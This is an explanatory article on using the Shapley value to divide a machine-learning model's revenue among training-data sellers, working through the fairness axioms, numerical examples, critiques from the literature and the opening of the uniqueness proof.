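# Sharing model revenue among data sellers by the Shapley value: the axioms and the uniqueness claim

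## What is being divided, and how does the Shapley value divide it?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing money that several parties have earned together. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve jointly and how they might share the proceeds. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, devised it in 1951.

Since 2019, computer scientists have proposed using the Shapley value to divide a buyer's payment for a machine-learning model among the suppliers of its training data. It gives an amount for every supplier, no matter how their data overlap. Researchers who recommend it usually cite a theorem that no other division satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions.

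### One payment for a pool of data

In a data market, sellers hold training data, a marketplace pools it and trains a model, and a buyer pays for what the model can do. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) worked out one design in detail in *A Marketplace for Data*. In their example, retail stores sell minute-by-minute counts of foot traffic, and logistics companies pay for better demand forecasts. A company submits its past demand data and a bid for accuracy, such as 1,000 dollars for each percentage point by which the forecast improves. If the bid is below the marketplace's current price, the marketplace degrades the stores' data, for instance by adding noise, so that the company gets a worse forecast. It then fits a model, measures the gain in accuracy, charges the company for that gain, divides the revenue among the stores and adjusts the price for the next buyer. The company receives only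 predictions, not the stores' data.

The company bids for accuracy because it knows what a bad forecast costs but cannot know in advance which store's counts will improve the forecast. Data from two stores on the same street may also contain much the same information, so the value of either store's data depends on whether the other is selling too. Agarwal and colleagues therefore set one price for the whole pool, partly because the computation needed to learn a separate price for every dataset grows exponentially with the number of sellers.

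The buyer pays a single sum, which depends on how well the model performs and how much the buyer values performance, but not on which store's data improved the model. The marketplace therefore needs another way to divide the money among the stores.

### What each group of sellers could earn

The model's developer can decide how to divide the revenue by considering the models it might have trained on less data. A *coalition* is any subset of the sellers. The *utility function* $U$ gives, for each coalition $S$, the money that a model trained only on that coalition's data would earn. $U(\emptyset)=0$ because without data there is no model to sell. A set of sellers and a utility function together form a *game*. Game theorists call $U$ the characteristic function and the set of all players the grand coalition, and *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the textbook version.

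Take three sellers, A, B and C. Suppose A and B are two firms that count pedestrians on the same streets, so that either firm's counts serve as well as the other's. C sells a table that matches each street to the shops on it, which is useless alone but helpful once there are counts to attach it to. In thousands of dollars, the coalitions could earn:

| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
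|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Only the last figure is an actual payment. The other six are for models that nobody buys, but the marketplace would still have to train and price them. The number of coalitions doubles with each additional seller, so this becomes a serious burden in practice.

The figures also depend on assumptions. Serrano points out that the standard formulation assumes players outside a coalition cannot reduce what the coalition achieves. In the example, A and C earn 90 without B, but a real B might offer the same buyer a cheaper model and drive the price down, and $U$ does not account for this. The theory also needs a currency that players can transfer to one another at a one-to-one rate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, thought that many economic situations meet such conditions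 at least to a first approximation, and a market that pays in dollars clearly has such a currency.

Machine-learning papers often use a measure of performance where this definition uses money. Agarwal and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1 and assume that the buyer values each unit of it equally, so converting scores into money does not change the sellers' proportions. A model that guesses at random between two equally common labels is right half the time, and nobody should pay for that, so they rescale accuracy to make 50% count as 0 and 100% count as 1. If the buyer's willingness to pay is not proportional to the score, for example because a forecast below 80% accuracy is worthless to it, shares based on the score and shares based on money can differ.

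### Contributions that depend on who came before

A seller's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in $U$ when the seller joins, $U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)$. It varies with the coalition. A adds 60 to an empty pool, 90 to C, and nothing to any pool that already contains B.

Two simple payment rules each use one of these numbers, and both go wrong. The marketplace could pay each seller what its data would earn alone. A and B would then get 60 each and C nothing, a total of 120 when only 90 came in, even though the model earns 30 more with C's table than without it. Under a second rule, leave-one-out, the marketplace would pay each seller the revenue lost if only that seller left the full pool. A and B would get nothing, because each one's data can replace the other's, while C would get 30, leaving 60 undistributed. Agarwal and colleagues reject leave-one-out because two sellers with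 identical data would both receive zero, however useful the data.

The Shapley value uses all of a seller's marginal contributions. Imagine that the sellers join the pool one at a time, in an order drawn at random, with every order equally likely. Each seller collects whatever its arrival adds. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders. For $n$ sellers,

$$\phi_i(U)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\Big],$$

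where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of sellers who come before seller $i$ in the order $\pi$. With three sellers there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
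| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **20** | **90** |

In the fifth row, for instance, C comes first, and its table earns nothing alone. A then raises earnings from 0 to 90, and B, coming last, adds nothing. A's column sums to 210, and a sixth of that is 35. C's column sums to 120, and a sixth of that is 20.

Many of the orders repeat the same comparison. Both orders that begin with A, for example, credit A with $U(A)-U(\emptyset)$. Grouping the repeats gives the other common form of the rule, a sum over coalitions:

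$$\phi_i(U)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\Delta_i(S),\qquad w_S=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

$N$ is the set of all sellers, $|S|$ is the number of sellers in $S$, and $\Delta_i(S)$ is seller $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The weight $w_S$ is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before seller $i$. Those members can line up in $|S|!$ ways and the sellers after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders. Many data papers write the same weight as $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\big)$. In that form the rule amounts to choosing a coalition size at random, from 0 to $n-1$, and then choosing at random among the coalitions of that size.

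With three sellers the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For A this gives

$$\tfrac13(60)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(90)+\tfrac13(0)=20+15=35,$$

and for C

$$\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(30)+\tfrac16(30)+\tfrac13(30)=5+5+10=20.$$

### Where the 35, 35 and 20 come from

The result is easier to understand if the revenue is split into two parts. The pool earns 60 if it contains at least one of A and B, and another 30 if it also contains C. Because the formula only adds and averages differences, applying it to each part separately and adding the results gives the same answer.

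In the first part, C contributes nothing to the 60, and A and B are in the same position, so they get 30 each. The second part is a game that Shapley solved in his 1967 paper. Some players hold a right glove and others a left glove, a pair sells for one dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. In his table for two right gloves and one left, each holder of a right glove gets about 0.167 dollars and the holder of the left gets 0.667. Multiplying by 30 gives A and B 5 each and C 20. The two parts add up to 35 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C.

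Shapley remarked that the value favours the short side of the market, here the single left glove, but still gives the long side something. Under ordinary price competition, a good in oversupply would fetch nothing. A and B are in oversupply with respect to the extra 30, yet together they keep a third of it.

B receives 35 even though the model earns 90 with or without it. The model also earns 90 without A, but a pool with neither of them earns nothing. B's presence changes what the others earn. If only A and C were selling, A would add 60 or 90 depending on the order, which averages to 75, and C would add 30 or 0, which averages to 15. When B joins, the buyer still pays 90, but A drops from 75 to 35 and C rises from 15 to 20. A is no longer the only source of pedestrian counts, so one can reasonably think it should earn less. One can also think it strange that a seller who adds nothing to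 the final product receives more than a third of the money. The arithmetic does not settle which view is right, but it does show that a dataset's Shapley value depends on who else is in the pool.

### From RAND to training data

Shapley first derived the value in a 1951 RAND memorandum, *Notes on the N-Person Game — II*. According to Krell's *The Work*, a set of summaries for Shapley's centennial, the memorandum started with three-player games in which the total payoff is constant, then moved to three-player games in general. The published version, *A value for n-person games*, followed in 1953.

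Game theory assumes that players can judge the worth of any prospect, including having to play a game. Shapley originally wanted to work out what playing a game is worth to each player, rather than how to divide a bill. He proved that exactly one way of assigning these values satisfies his three axioms. The values add up to what all the players can earn together, so they also serve as a division, and by 1967 he was using them that way. In one model from his paper that year, a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants own only their labour, and Shapley calls the resulting split of the crop a "fair division" solution. Krell lists later applications to aircraft landing fees, the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority and the power of stockholders in a corporation.

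The Shapley value was later applied to data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, credit two earlier groups, in 2001 and 2017, with using it to calculate compensation for personal data. Those studies used models of data's worth that were simple enough to give a neat formula for the Shapley value. There is no such shortcut for a trained model, because one has to train it to find out how good it is.

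Jia and colleagues were motivated by a system they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, in which patients place part of their medical records on a "data market" and analysts pay to train a model on them. The analysts' payment must then be divided among the patients. Jia and colleagues treat each patient as a player, let $U$ measure the model's performance, such as its accuracy on test data, and assign each patient a Shapley value. Most of their paper concerns ways to estimate those values with less computation.

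Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, start from a similar question. A neural network learns to predict heart disease from the medical histories and diagnoses of a thousand patients, and they ask how much each patient should be paid. Their measure, Data Shapley, can value either a single record or a whole set of records. In one experiment they valued patient data from 22 health centres across the UK, used to train models that predict colon, skin and breast cancer. The Nottingham centre's value for colon cancer was clearly negative. Ghorbani and Zou suspected an unusual mix of patients. Older people in the general population are more likely to be diagnosed with colon cancer, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients in the Nottingham data did not differ significantly. A negative value is useful for finding bad data, but as a payment it would mean that the centre owes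 money for taking part.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed their marketplace in the same year, and it was the only one of the three that fully described buyers, bids and prices. They applied the Shapley formula to the gain in prediction quality and used the results as the sellers' fractions of the buyer's payment.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes a shift in later work, which increasingly treats the owner of a dataset as the player. In the hospital system of Jia and colleagues, the sellers were patients. In the opening example of *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), the sellers are hospitals that give access to anonymized patient records, and a market operator tests models for different groups of hospitals and pays them by Shapley value. The same records can therefore enter the calculation under different owners. *A Survey on Data Markets*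 (2024) cites a dozen studies that share revenue among data sellers by the Shapley value, and notes that others have proposed it for sharing royalties in disputes over AI and copyright.

### The claim that no other rule will do

These papers mostly defend the Shapley value by its uniqueness, though they could have relied on its definition alone, since averaging over every order of arrival is obviously even-handed. Jia and colleagues call it "the unique value division scheme" that has three properties: group rationality, fairness and additivity. Group rationality means that the payments add up to everything the sellers' data earned. Fairness means that sellers who contribute identically receive the same and sellers who never contribute receive nothing. Additivity means that the payments for two uses of the data add up to the payment for both uses combined. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020)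 repeats the point for a general audience, calling the Shapley value "the only profit allocation scheme" with these properties.

Agarwal and colleagues state the uniqueness claim as a theorem and credit it to Shapley. They list four conditions because they count the two halves of fairness separately. Pei (2020), in *A Survey on Data Pricing*, gives the same four as the basic requirements for a fair market in which several sellers share one payment, and writes that the Shapley value is the "unique allocation of payment that satisfies all the requirements". Ghorbani and Zou list only three conditions, omitting the requirement that payments add up to the total, and conclude that any valuation meeting the three must be the Shapley formula multiplied by some constant. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) states that the Shapley value is the only measure that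 provably satisfies efficiency, symmetry, zero element and additivity.

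## What do group rationality, fairness and additivity ask of a payment rule?

The three properties that Jia and colleagues name amount to four conditions, because "fairness" has two parts. Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*, call these parts "symmetry" and "zero element". They use "Shapley fairness" for all four conditions, so "fairness" can mean two conditions or four, depending on the paper.

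In the table below, $\phi_i(U)$ is the amount that a payment rule, not necessarily the Shapley value, pays seller $i$ when the utility function is $U$.

| Condition | Other names | Formal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Group rationality | efficiency, balance | $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(U)=U(N)$ |
| Symmetry | first half of "fairness" | If $U(S\cup\{i\})=U(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(U)=\phi_j(U)$ |
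| Null player property | zero element, dummy; second half of "fairness" | If $U(S\cup\{i\})=U(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(U)=0$ |
| Additivity | linearity, when it also covers rescaling | $\phi_i(U+V)=\phi_i(U)+\phi_i(V)$ |

### Group rationality

The payments to A, B and C must add up to 90, the revenue received. Paying each seller its stand-alone earnings would total 120, and paying leave-one-out values would total 30, so neither rule meets this requirement. Jia and colleagues reason that any rational group would expect to share out everything it earned together. The marketplace also cannot pay out more than it received, and if it pays out less, somebody has to decide who keeps the rest.

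Luce and Raiffa, in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), thought group rationality too strong a condition for Shapley's original purpose of valuing a game before anyone plays it. Players may fail to reach the best joint outcome, so they considered it "wishful thinking" for all the players to expect a full share. They did not object to the condition when an arbiter uses it to divide a sum, which is what a data marketplace does once it has the buyer's money.

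Researchers who use the Shapley value to rank a model's input variables raise a different objection. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why the importance of separate variables should add up to a total when the variables interact, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that this requirement may distort the scores of correlated variables. The objection matters more when the Shapley value is used to measure a dataset's quality than when it is used to set payments, because payments have to add up to a total.

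The name "group rationality" is misleading, because many game theorists use it for another condition. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* define the core by efficiency, which means that the payments add up to the total, and group rationality, which means that no coalition receives less than it could earn by itself. The division 35, 35, 20 is not group rational in this sense, because A and C receive 55 between them and could earn 90 without B. A marketplace that advertises a "group rational" rule in the data papers' sense promises only to distribute all the money, and a group of its sellers may still earn more by leaving.

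### Is the marketplace one of the players?

Since the players receive all of $U(N)$, it matters who counts as a player. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, point out that dividing a model's whole performance among its training data implicitly gives the data all the credit, although a better learning algorithm would also have raised performance. If only the sellers are players, the marketplace that designed the algorithm and paid for the computers gets nothing.

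The simplest remedy is for the marketplace to charge a fee. If it keeps 20% of the payment, 72 remains, and the sellers receive 28, 28 and 16, in the same proportions as before.

Another remedy is to make the party that trains the model a player. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, call this party the analyst. In their version of the game, a coalition that includes the analyst earns what its sellers' data would earn in the original game, and a coalition without the analyst earns nothing. With sellers A, B and C, the analyst is equally likely to arrive after zero, one, two or three sellers. On arrival it collects everything that the data of the sellers already present can earn, which averages 0, 40, 80 and 90 in the four cases. The analyst therefore receives the mean, 52.5, and each seller receives 12.5.

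The analyst therefore takes more than half the money, and its presence also changes the sellers' relative shares. A and B used to earn 35 each and C earned 20, but now all three earn the same. A seller can collect only if it arrives after the analyst, so late arrivals count for more than before. This favors C, which still adds 30 when it comes last, whereas A and B add nothing in that position.

Yona and colleagues found a problem with adding algorithms to the game as ordinary players. Suppose a developer submits a supposedly new algorithm that is secretly identical to an existing one, and both algorithms join as players. The two are then interchangeable and receive equal shares. In the running example, with the three sellers and both algorithms in the game, each algorithm would receive 18.5, so the developer would earn 18.5 for no work. Their alternative, Extended Shapley, pays the developer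 only for improvement over a baseline algorithm that everyone already has:

$$\phi_{\text{dev}}=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\big[U_{\text{new}}(S)-U_{\text{old}}(S)\big].$$

This is the average gain from the new algorithm over pools drawn by picking a size at random, from 0 to $n$, and then a random pool of that size. A developer who relabels the old algorithm gets nothing, and the sellers get 35, 35 and 20 again. If the old algorithm earns nothing on any data, the developer gets 52.5, as the analyst did. The table also shows an intermediate case where the old algorithm earns two thirds as much as the new one from every coalition's data.

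| Who shares the 90 | Marketplace or developer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers only | 0 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Sellers, after a 20% fee | 18 | 28 | 28 | 16 |
| Sellers and an analyst | 52.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Sellers and a developer, with a two-thirds baseline | 17.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |

Extended Shapley also counts gains on small pools of data that nobody will use, so a marketplace using this rule could pay a developer for an algorithm that did not improve the model being sold. On three disease-prediction tasks, Yona and colleagues found that a random forest received a positive value relative to logistic regression, although its overall test performance was worse.

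Every row of the table distributes the full 90, and each division follows from applying fairness conditions to that row's list of players. The conditions do not determine which list is right, so the marketplace and its sellers have to agree on that some other way.

### Symmetry

Two sellers are symmetric if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither of them raises $U$ by the same amount. For A and B, the only such coalitions are the empty one and C alone. A and B are symmetric because each earns 60 alone and 90 with C. A rule that satisfies symmetry must pay them equally, but the amount could be 35 each, 45 each or nothing.

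Jia and colleagues justify the condition on the grounds that the sellers' names should play no role. A marketplace might instead pay each seller what its data added when it signed up. If A signed up first, B second and C third, A would receive 60, B nothing and C 30. The payments add up to 90, and a seller whose data never helps would receive nothing, but A gets 60 and B nothing only because A signed up first.

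Symmetry depends only on each seller's effect on $U$, not on how the sellers got their data. Suppose A pays people 30 to count pedestrians on street corners, while B buys phone-location records for 2. If their data have the same effect on $U$, each receives 35, so A makes a profit of 5 and B makes 33. The pedestrians may also have agreed to be counted, while the phone owners never gave consent. Symmetry still prevents the marketplace from paying A more for its higher costs or for any consent it obtained.

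Putting the costs into the utility function does not help. A's cost of 30 would reduce its marginal contribution to every coalition by 30, so its Shapley value would fall from 35 to 5, which is the profit it already makes when costs are left out. Under the Shapley value each seller bears its own costs.

Defenders of the rule can reply that one condition need not serve every aim of data pricing. Pei lists privacy protection and truthfulness as aims alongside fairness, and a marketplace can pursue those two by other means. It can refuse data whose subjects did not consent, or reimburse costs before it divides the remaining revenue. This works well for consent but less well for costs, because only the sellers know their costs and they have a reason to exaggerate them.

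A related objection concerns where data came from. Suppose B derived its counts from A's. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal by Frye and colleagues for the similar case in which one model input causes another. The proposal gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which the cause comes before its effect. If A must always join before B, the possible orders are A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. A then receives 70, B nothing and C 20. Many people would find this fairer than 35 each for A and B, but it requires knowing the data's history, which $U$ does not include. A rule based on $U$ alone treats an original and its copy alike, which gives sellers a reason to copy.

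Symmetry can also require equal payments to sellers who look very unequal. If the model earned 90 with all three sellers' data and nothing if any seller's data were missing, the three would be symmetric, so group rationality and symmetry would give each of them 30, even if A supplied ten million records and C supplied ten. Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect in feature attribution. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that average zero, each input gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. Equal shares are defensible as payment, since any one of the three sellers could have prevented the sale, but they are a poor measure of the quality of each seller's data.

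Symmetry applies only to exact ties. If B's data alone earned 59 instead of 60, a rule could give A 70 and B nothing without violating symmetry. Real datasets almost never tie exactly, so the condition constrains payments very little by itself, and it matters because of what it implies together with the other conditions.

### The null player property

A seller who adds nothing to any coalition must receive nothing. Each of the three sellers in the example adds something to at least one coalition, so the condition has no effect on how the marketplace divides the 90.

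The condition that useless data earns nothing would have an effect if a fourth firm, D, offered a file that improved no forecast. The Shapley value would pay D nothing and still pay the other three firms 35, 35 and 20. An equal split would pay D 22.5 for its useless file, which would encourage other firms to register useless files too. Both buyers and sellers therefore have a good reason to accept the condition.

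The equal split satisfies symmetry but fails the null player property. Paying by date of registration satisfies the null player property, since a useless seller receives nothing, but it fails symmetry because identical sellers receive different amounts. Neither half of "fairness" implies the other, so a paper has to defend each one separately.

*The Shapley value* uses a somewhat stronger condition, called "dummy". If a seller adds to every coalition exactly what it could earn alone, it must receive that amount. The null player is the special case in which the seller earns nothing alone.

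Some critics think the condition applies too rarely. In the variable-importance setting, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* points out that a variable scores zero only if it is independent of both the quantity to predict and all the other variables, so irrelevant variables can receive positive scores. *Feature Importance* questions why the conditions should refer to every possible submodel. In a data market, the corresponding complaint is that B receives 35 even though its data doesn't improve the final model.

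A broader condition could instead give nothing to any seller whose departure would leave the final revenue unchanged. In the example, both A and B would then get nothing, since either can leave without reducing revenue. Group rationality would require C to receive the full 90, even though C's table earns nothing without A's or B's counts. The requirement to look at every coalition prevents this, but it also means that redundant sellers get paid.

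Other critics object that a seller may deserve something even if its data is useless. In the hospital system that Jia and colleagues were building, a patient who hands over a medical record takes the same privacy risk whether or not the record makes the model more accurate. The measured effect also depends on how the buyer tests the model, so a record of a rare disease can have no effect because nobody in the test set has the disease. A marketplace can pay every participant a flat fee and divide only the remainder by contribution. That seems reasonable, but the fee has to be justified on grounds other than the four conditions.

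### Additivity

Group rationality and symmetry still allow any division of the form $(x, x, 90-2x)$, including 45, 45 and 0 as well as 0, 0 and 90. Narrowing this down requires comparing the game with other games, and additivity provides a way to do that.

Suppose a second buyer wants C's table for a business directory. This buyer pays 30 if the pool contains C's data and nothing otherwise. Call its utility function $V$. A and B are null players in $V$, so they receive nothing and C receives 30.

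The marketplace could divide the two payments separately and add up the results, or it could put both payments into one account and divide 120. In the joint account, A alone or B alone earns 60, C alone earns 30, A and B together earn 60, and every coalition of C with at least one of the others earns 120. C's Shapley value in the joint account is

$$\tfrac13(30)+\tfrac16(60)+\tfrac16(60)+\tfrac13(60)=10+10+10+20=50.$$

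| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer's payment | 35 | 35 | 20 | 90 |
| Second buyer's payment | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Sum of the separate accounts | 35 | 35 | 50 | 120 |
| Joint account | 35 | 35 | 50 | 120 |

The two methods agree, as additivity requires. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule without this property, which gives null players nothing and splits the money equally among everyone else. With separate accounts, the sellers receive 30 each from the first buyer and C receives another 30 from the second, for totals of 30, 30 and 60. The joint account has no null players, so each seller receives 40. If the marketplace merged the two accounts, C would lose 20 and A and B would gain 10 each. Additivity prevents such bookkeeping disputes, which gives sellers who distrust the marketplace's accountants a reason to want it.

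Jia and colleagues defend additivity on similar grounds. A marketplace can calculate shares separately for each application of the data, which they think brings "transparency and decentralizability". A seller can check its share of one sale without seeing the other sales.

Additivity also saves work when buyers pay by the record, because a marketplace can divide the price of each record separately and add up the shares. Luo and colleagues study this case. In their example, two social media companies each hold data on the same customer, and an integration company holds a table that links products and brands to their manufacturers. Either social media company can produce the finished record together with the integration company. This is the glove game again, so if the record sells for one dollar, the integration company gets two thirds of it and the social media companies get a sixth each.

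Ghorbani and Zou note that a model's test score is usually a sum over test examples, and they expect a data point's value for two test examples together to be the sum of its values for each. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) define a dataset's usefulness as a sum over training steps. Each term is how much the model's error would change at that step if only that dataset's examples contributed to the update. Additivity lets them calculate shares at each step and add them up during a single training run, instead of retraining the model on many subsets.

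These uses of additivity depend on the buyer's payment being proportional to the score. Otherwise, the payment is not a sum over test examples, and additivity gives no reason to divide it in the proportions that the marketplace calculated example by example.

### The case against additivity

*The Shapley value* calls symmetry and the dummy condition clearly desirable but finds additivity harder to justify in general. It accepts additivity when $U$ is an expected payoff, since one can add up the possible outcomes, and when people share the costs of separate services. In other cases, players may behave in the combined game in ways unrelated to how they behave in either game alone.

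Luce and Raiffa made this objection in 1957, writing that the condition was "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In a data-market version of their example, one buyer pays 1 for the data of sellers P and Q together, and another pays 1 for the data of Q and R together. If the marketplace treats each sale separately, each pair splits its payment equally, so P receives ½, Q receives 1 and R receives ½. This is also the Shapley value of the combined game.

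P and R have no reason to cooperate in either sale alone, but they do when both sales are considered together. Without Q they earn nothing, but if both refuse to sell, Q earns nothing either. One can treat this as a negotiation between Q on one side and P and R on the other, with each side taking half of the 2, which gives the Shapley value. One can also say that all three sellers are needed to earn the full 2 and should receive ⅔ each, which is not the Shapley value.

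Luce and Raiffa changed the example so that the two-sided negotiation no longer gives the Shapley value. In the new version, the second buyer needs the data of all three sellers. P and Q can earn 1 by themselves, and adding R brings in another 1. If the pair and R each take half of the additional 1, P and Q end up with ¾ each and R with ½. If the three sellers share it equally, P and Q get ⅚ each and R gets ⅓, which is the Shapley value. Neither argument gives the Shapley value in both games, so a person who finds one of the arguments convincing has to reject additivity in one of the games.

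This is a serious objection to additivity as a principle of fairness. It has less force against a marketplace that commits to its payment rule before any sale, because its sellers do not negotiate over each payment. P and R could still threaten to withdraw together, and additivity does not prevent this. Luce and Raiffa themselves said that, if asked to arbitrate, they would use the Shapley value "for lack of any explicit alternative".

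Kumar and colleagues repeat the old criticism for feature attribution and add that the sum of two games there is "not especially meaningful". In a data market, though, the sum is the revenue from two sales. Additivity also suits data better than most goods because, as Pei notes, one customer's use of an information good doesn't reduce what is left for the next. The revenues may still not add up if the buyers compete and each pays less once the other has the same model. $U+V$ is then not the revenue from selling to both, and additivity has no bearing on how to divide that revenue.

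Additivity is thus the easiest of the four conditions to reject, and a seller who rejects it can also reject a uniqueness theorem that relies on it. That alone does not rule out the Shapley value, because Young and Myerson each derived the same rule without assuming additivity, as *The Shapley value* reports.

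## Why does only one rule satisfy all the axioms?

Shapley's theorem concerns payment rules that give every seller an amount in every possible game with a given set of sellers. The Shapley value is the only such rule that satisfies group rationality, symmetry, the null player property and additivity.

The proof needs only school algebra. It first shows that the Shapley value meets all four axioms. This step is needed because axioms that each seem reasonable can contradict one another, so that no rule meets them all. The proof then shows that any rule that meets the four axioms must pay the same amounts as the Shapley value in every game.

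Many game theorists count three axioms instead of four. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the three that Shapley used in 1953, one of which combines group rationality with the null player property. Suppose that only members of a coalition $T$ affect earnings, so that $U(S)=U(S\cap T)$ for every coalition $S$. The combined axiom requires the payments to $T$'s members to add up to $U(T)$. The set of all sellers, $N$, is always such a coalition, which gives group rationality. If seller $i$ adds nothing to any coalition, the set of everyone else is also such a coalition. The others must then receive all of $U(N)$, so nothing remains for $i$.

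Sobolev's symmetry axiom also looks different, requiring that if sellers swap names, their payments swap too. If A and B add the same amount to every coalition, swapping their names doesn't change the game, so their payments must be equal. The proof uses only this equal-pay version.

### The Shapley value meets the four conditions

**Group rationality.** In any order of joining, the sellers' contributions add up to the final revenue, because every intermediate amount appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the order A, C, B,

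$$\big[U(A)-0\big]+\big[U(AC)-U(A)\big]+\big[U(ABC)-U(AC)\big]=U(ABC)=90.$$

Every order distributes 90, so the average over all orders does too.

**Null player property.** A seller who adds nothing to any coalition collects zero in every order, and the average of zeros is zero.

The Shapley value satisfies additivity. When a seller joins a pool under the utility function $U+V$, earnings rise by the seller's marginal contribution under $U$ plus its marginal contribution under $V$. The Shapley value averages these contributions, so a seller's value under $U+V$ is the sum of its values under $U$ and $V$.

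**Symmetry.** Let $i$ and $j$ be symmetric sellers. Pair each order with the order in which $i$ and $j$ trade places and everyone else stays put. Then $i$ collects in one order exactly what $j$ collects in the other. If $i$ comes before $j$, then $i$ joins some coalition $S$ that contains neither of them. In the paired order, $j$ joins the same $S$ and adds the same amount because the two are symmetric. If $i$ comes after $j$, then $i$ joins $S\cup\{j\}$ for some $S$, and in the paired order $j$ joins $S\cup\{i\}$. Both arrivals raise earnings from the same level, since $U(S\cup\{i\})=U(S\cup\{j\})$, to $U(S\cup\{i,j\})$. The averages for $i$ and $j$ are therefore equal. In the running example, A collects 90 in the order C, A, B, and B collects 90 in the order C, B, A.

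### A buyer who needs a whole group

The uniqueness proof starts with games so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide the revenue. In the *unanimity game* for a coalition $T$, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these earnings by $c$ gives a game in which the full group earns $c$.

For example, a buyer might pay 30 for A's pedestrian counts matched to C's table of shops, and nothing for anything less. Here $T$ is A and C, and $c$ is 30. Take any payment rule that satisfies group rationality, symmetry and the null player property:

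1. B is a null player, because its data never affects whether the buyer pays. B receives 0.
2. A and C are symmetric. Adding only one of them to a pool that lacks the other earns nothing, whichever one it is. They receive equal amounts.
3. The payments add up to 30. A and C therefore receive 15 each.

The same argument works for any group $T$ and any amount $c$. Sellers outside $T$ are null players, so they receive nothing. Sellers inside $T$ are symmetric and the payments total $c$, so each of them receives $c/|T|$.

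The argument also works when $c$ is negative. If every combination of sellers that contains both A and B loses 60, and every other combination breaks even, then A and B are charged 30 each. No buyer behaves this way, but the theorem is about rules that apply to every game, including this one. It does not settle whether the rule is still unique if it only has to cover realistic data markets.

### Every game is a sum of such games

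Real games rarely look like unanimity games. The running example doesn't, because A earns 60 alone and B can replace it. But one can build the example by adding unanimity games together, one for each coalition, with suitably chosen amounts. Game theorists call the amounts *dividends*, or Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a coalition $T$, written $c_T$, is what $T$ earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

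$$c_T=U(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T,\;R\neq\emptyset}c_R.$$

The calculation starts with single sellers and works up to larger groups. A single seller contains no smaller group, so its dividend is what it earns alone, which is 60 for A, 60 for B and 0 for C.

A and B together earn 60, but their separate dividends total 120, so the pair's dividend is $60-120=-60$, which corrects for counting the same pedestrian data twice. A and C together earn 90. Subtracting A's own dividend of 60 leaves a dividend of 30 for the pair, which is the extra money from matching the counts to the shops. B and C also have a dividend of 30.

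The smaller groups' dividends now add up to $60+60+0-60+30+30=120$. All three sellers together earn only 90, so the dividend for the full group is $-30$. The table of shops adds 30 to the revenue from A's counts alone and 30 to the revenue from B's alone, but it still adds only 30 when both sets of counts are in the pool.

In the next table, each row is a unanimity game multiplied by its dividend, and each column is a coalition. The table omits C's row because C's own dividend is zero.

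| Component | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 if A is in the pool | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 if B is in the pool | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| −60 if A and B both are | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| 30 if A and C both are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 if B and C both are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| −30 if all three are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
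| **Sum** | **60** | **60** | **0** | **60** | **90** | **90** | **90** |

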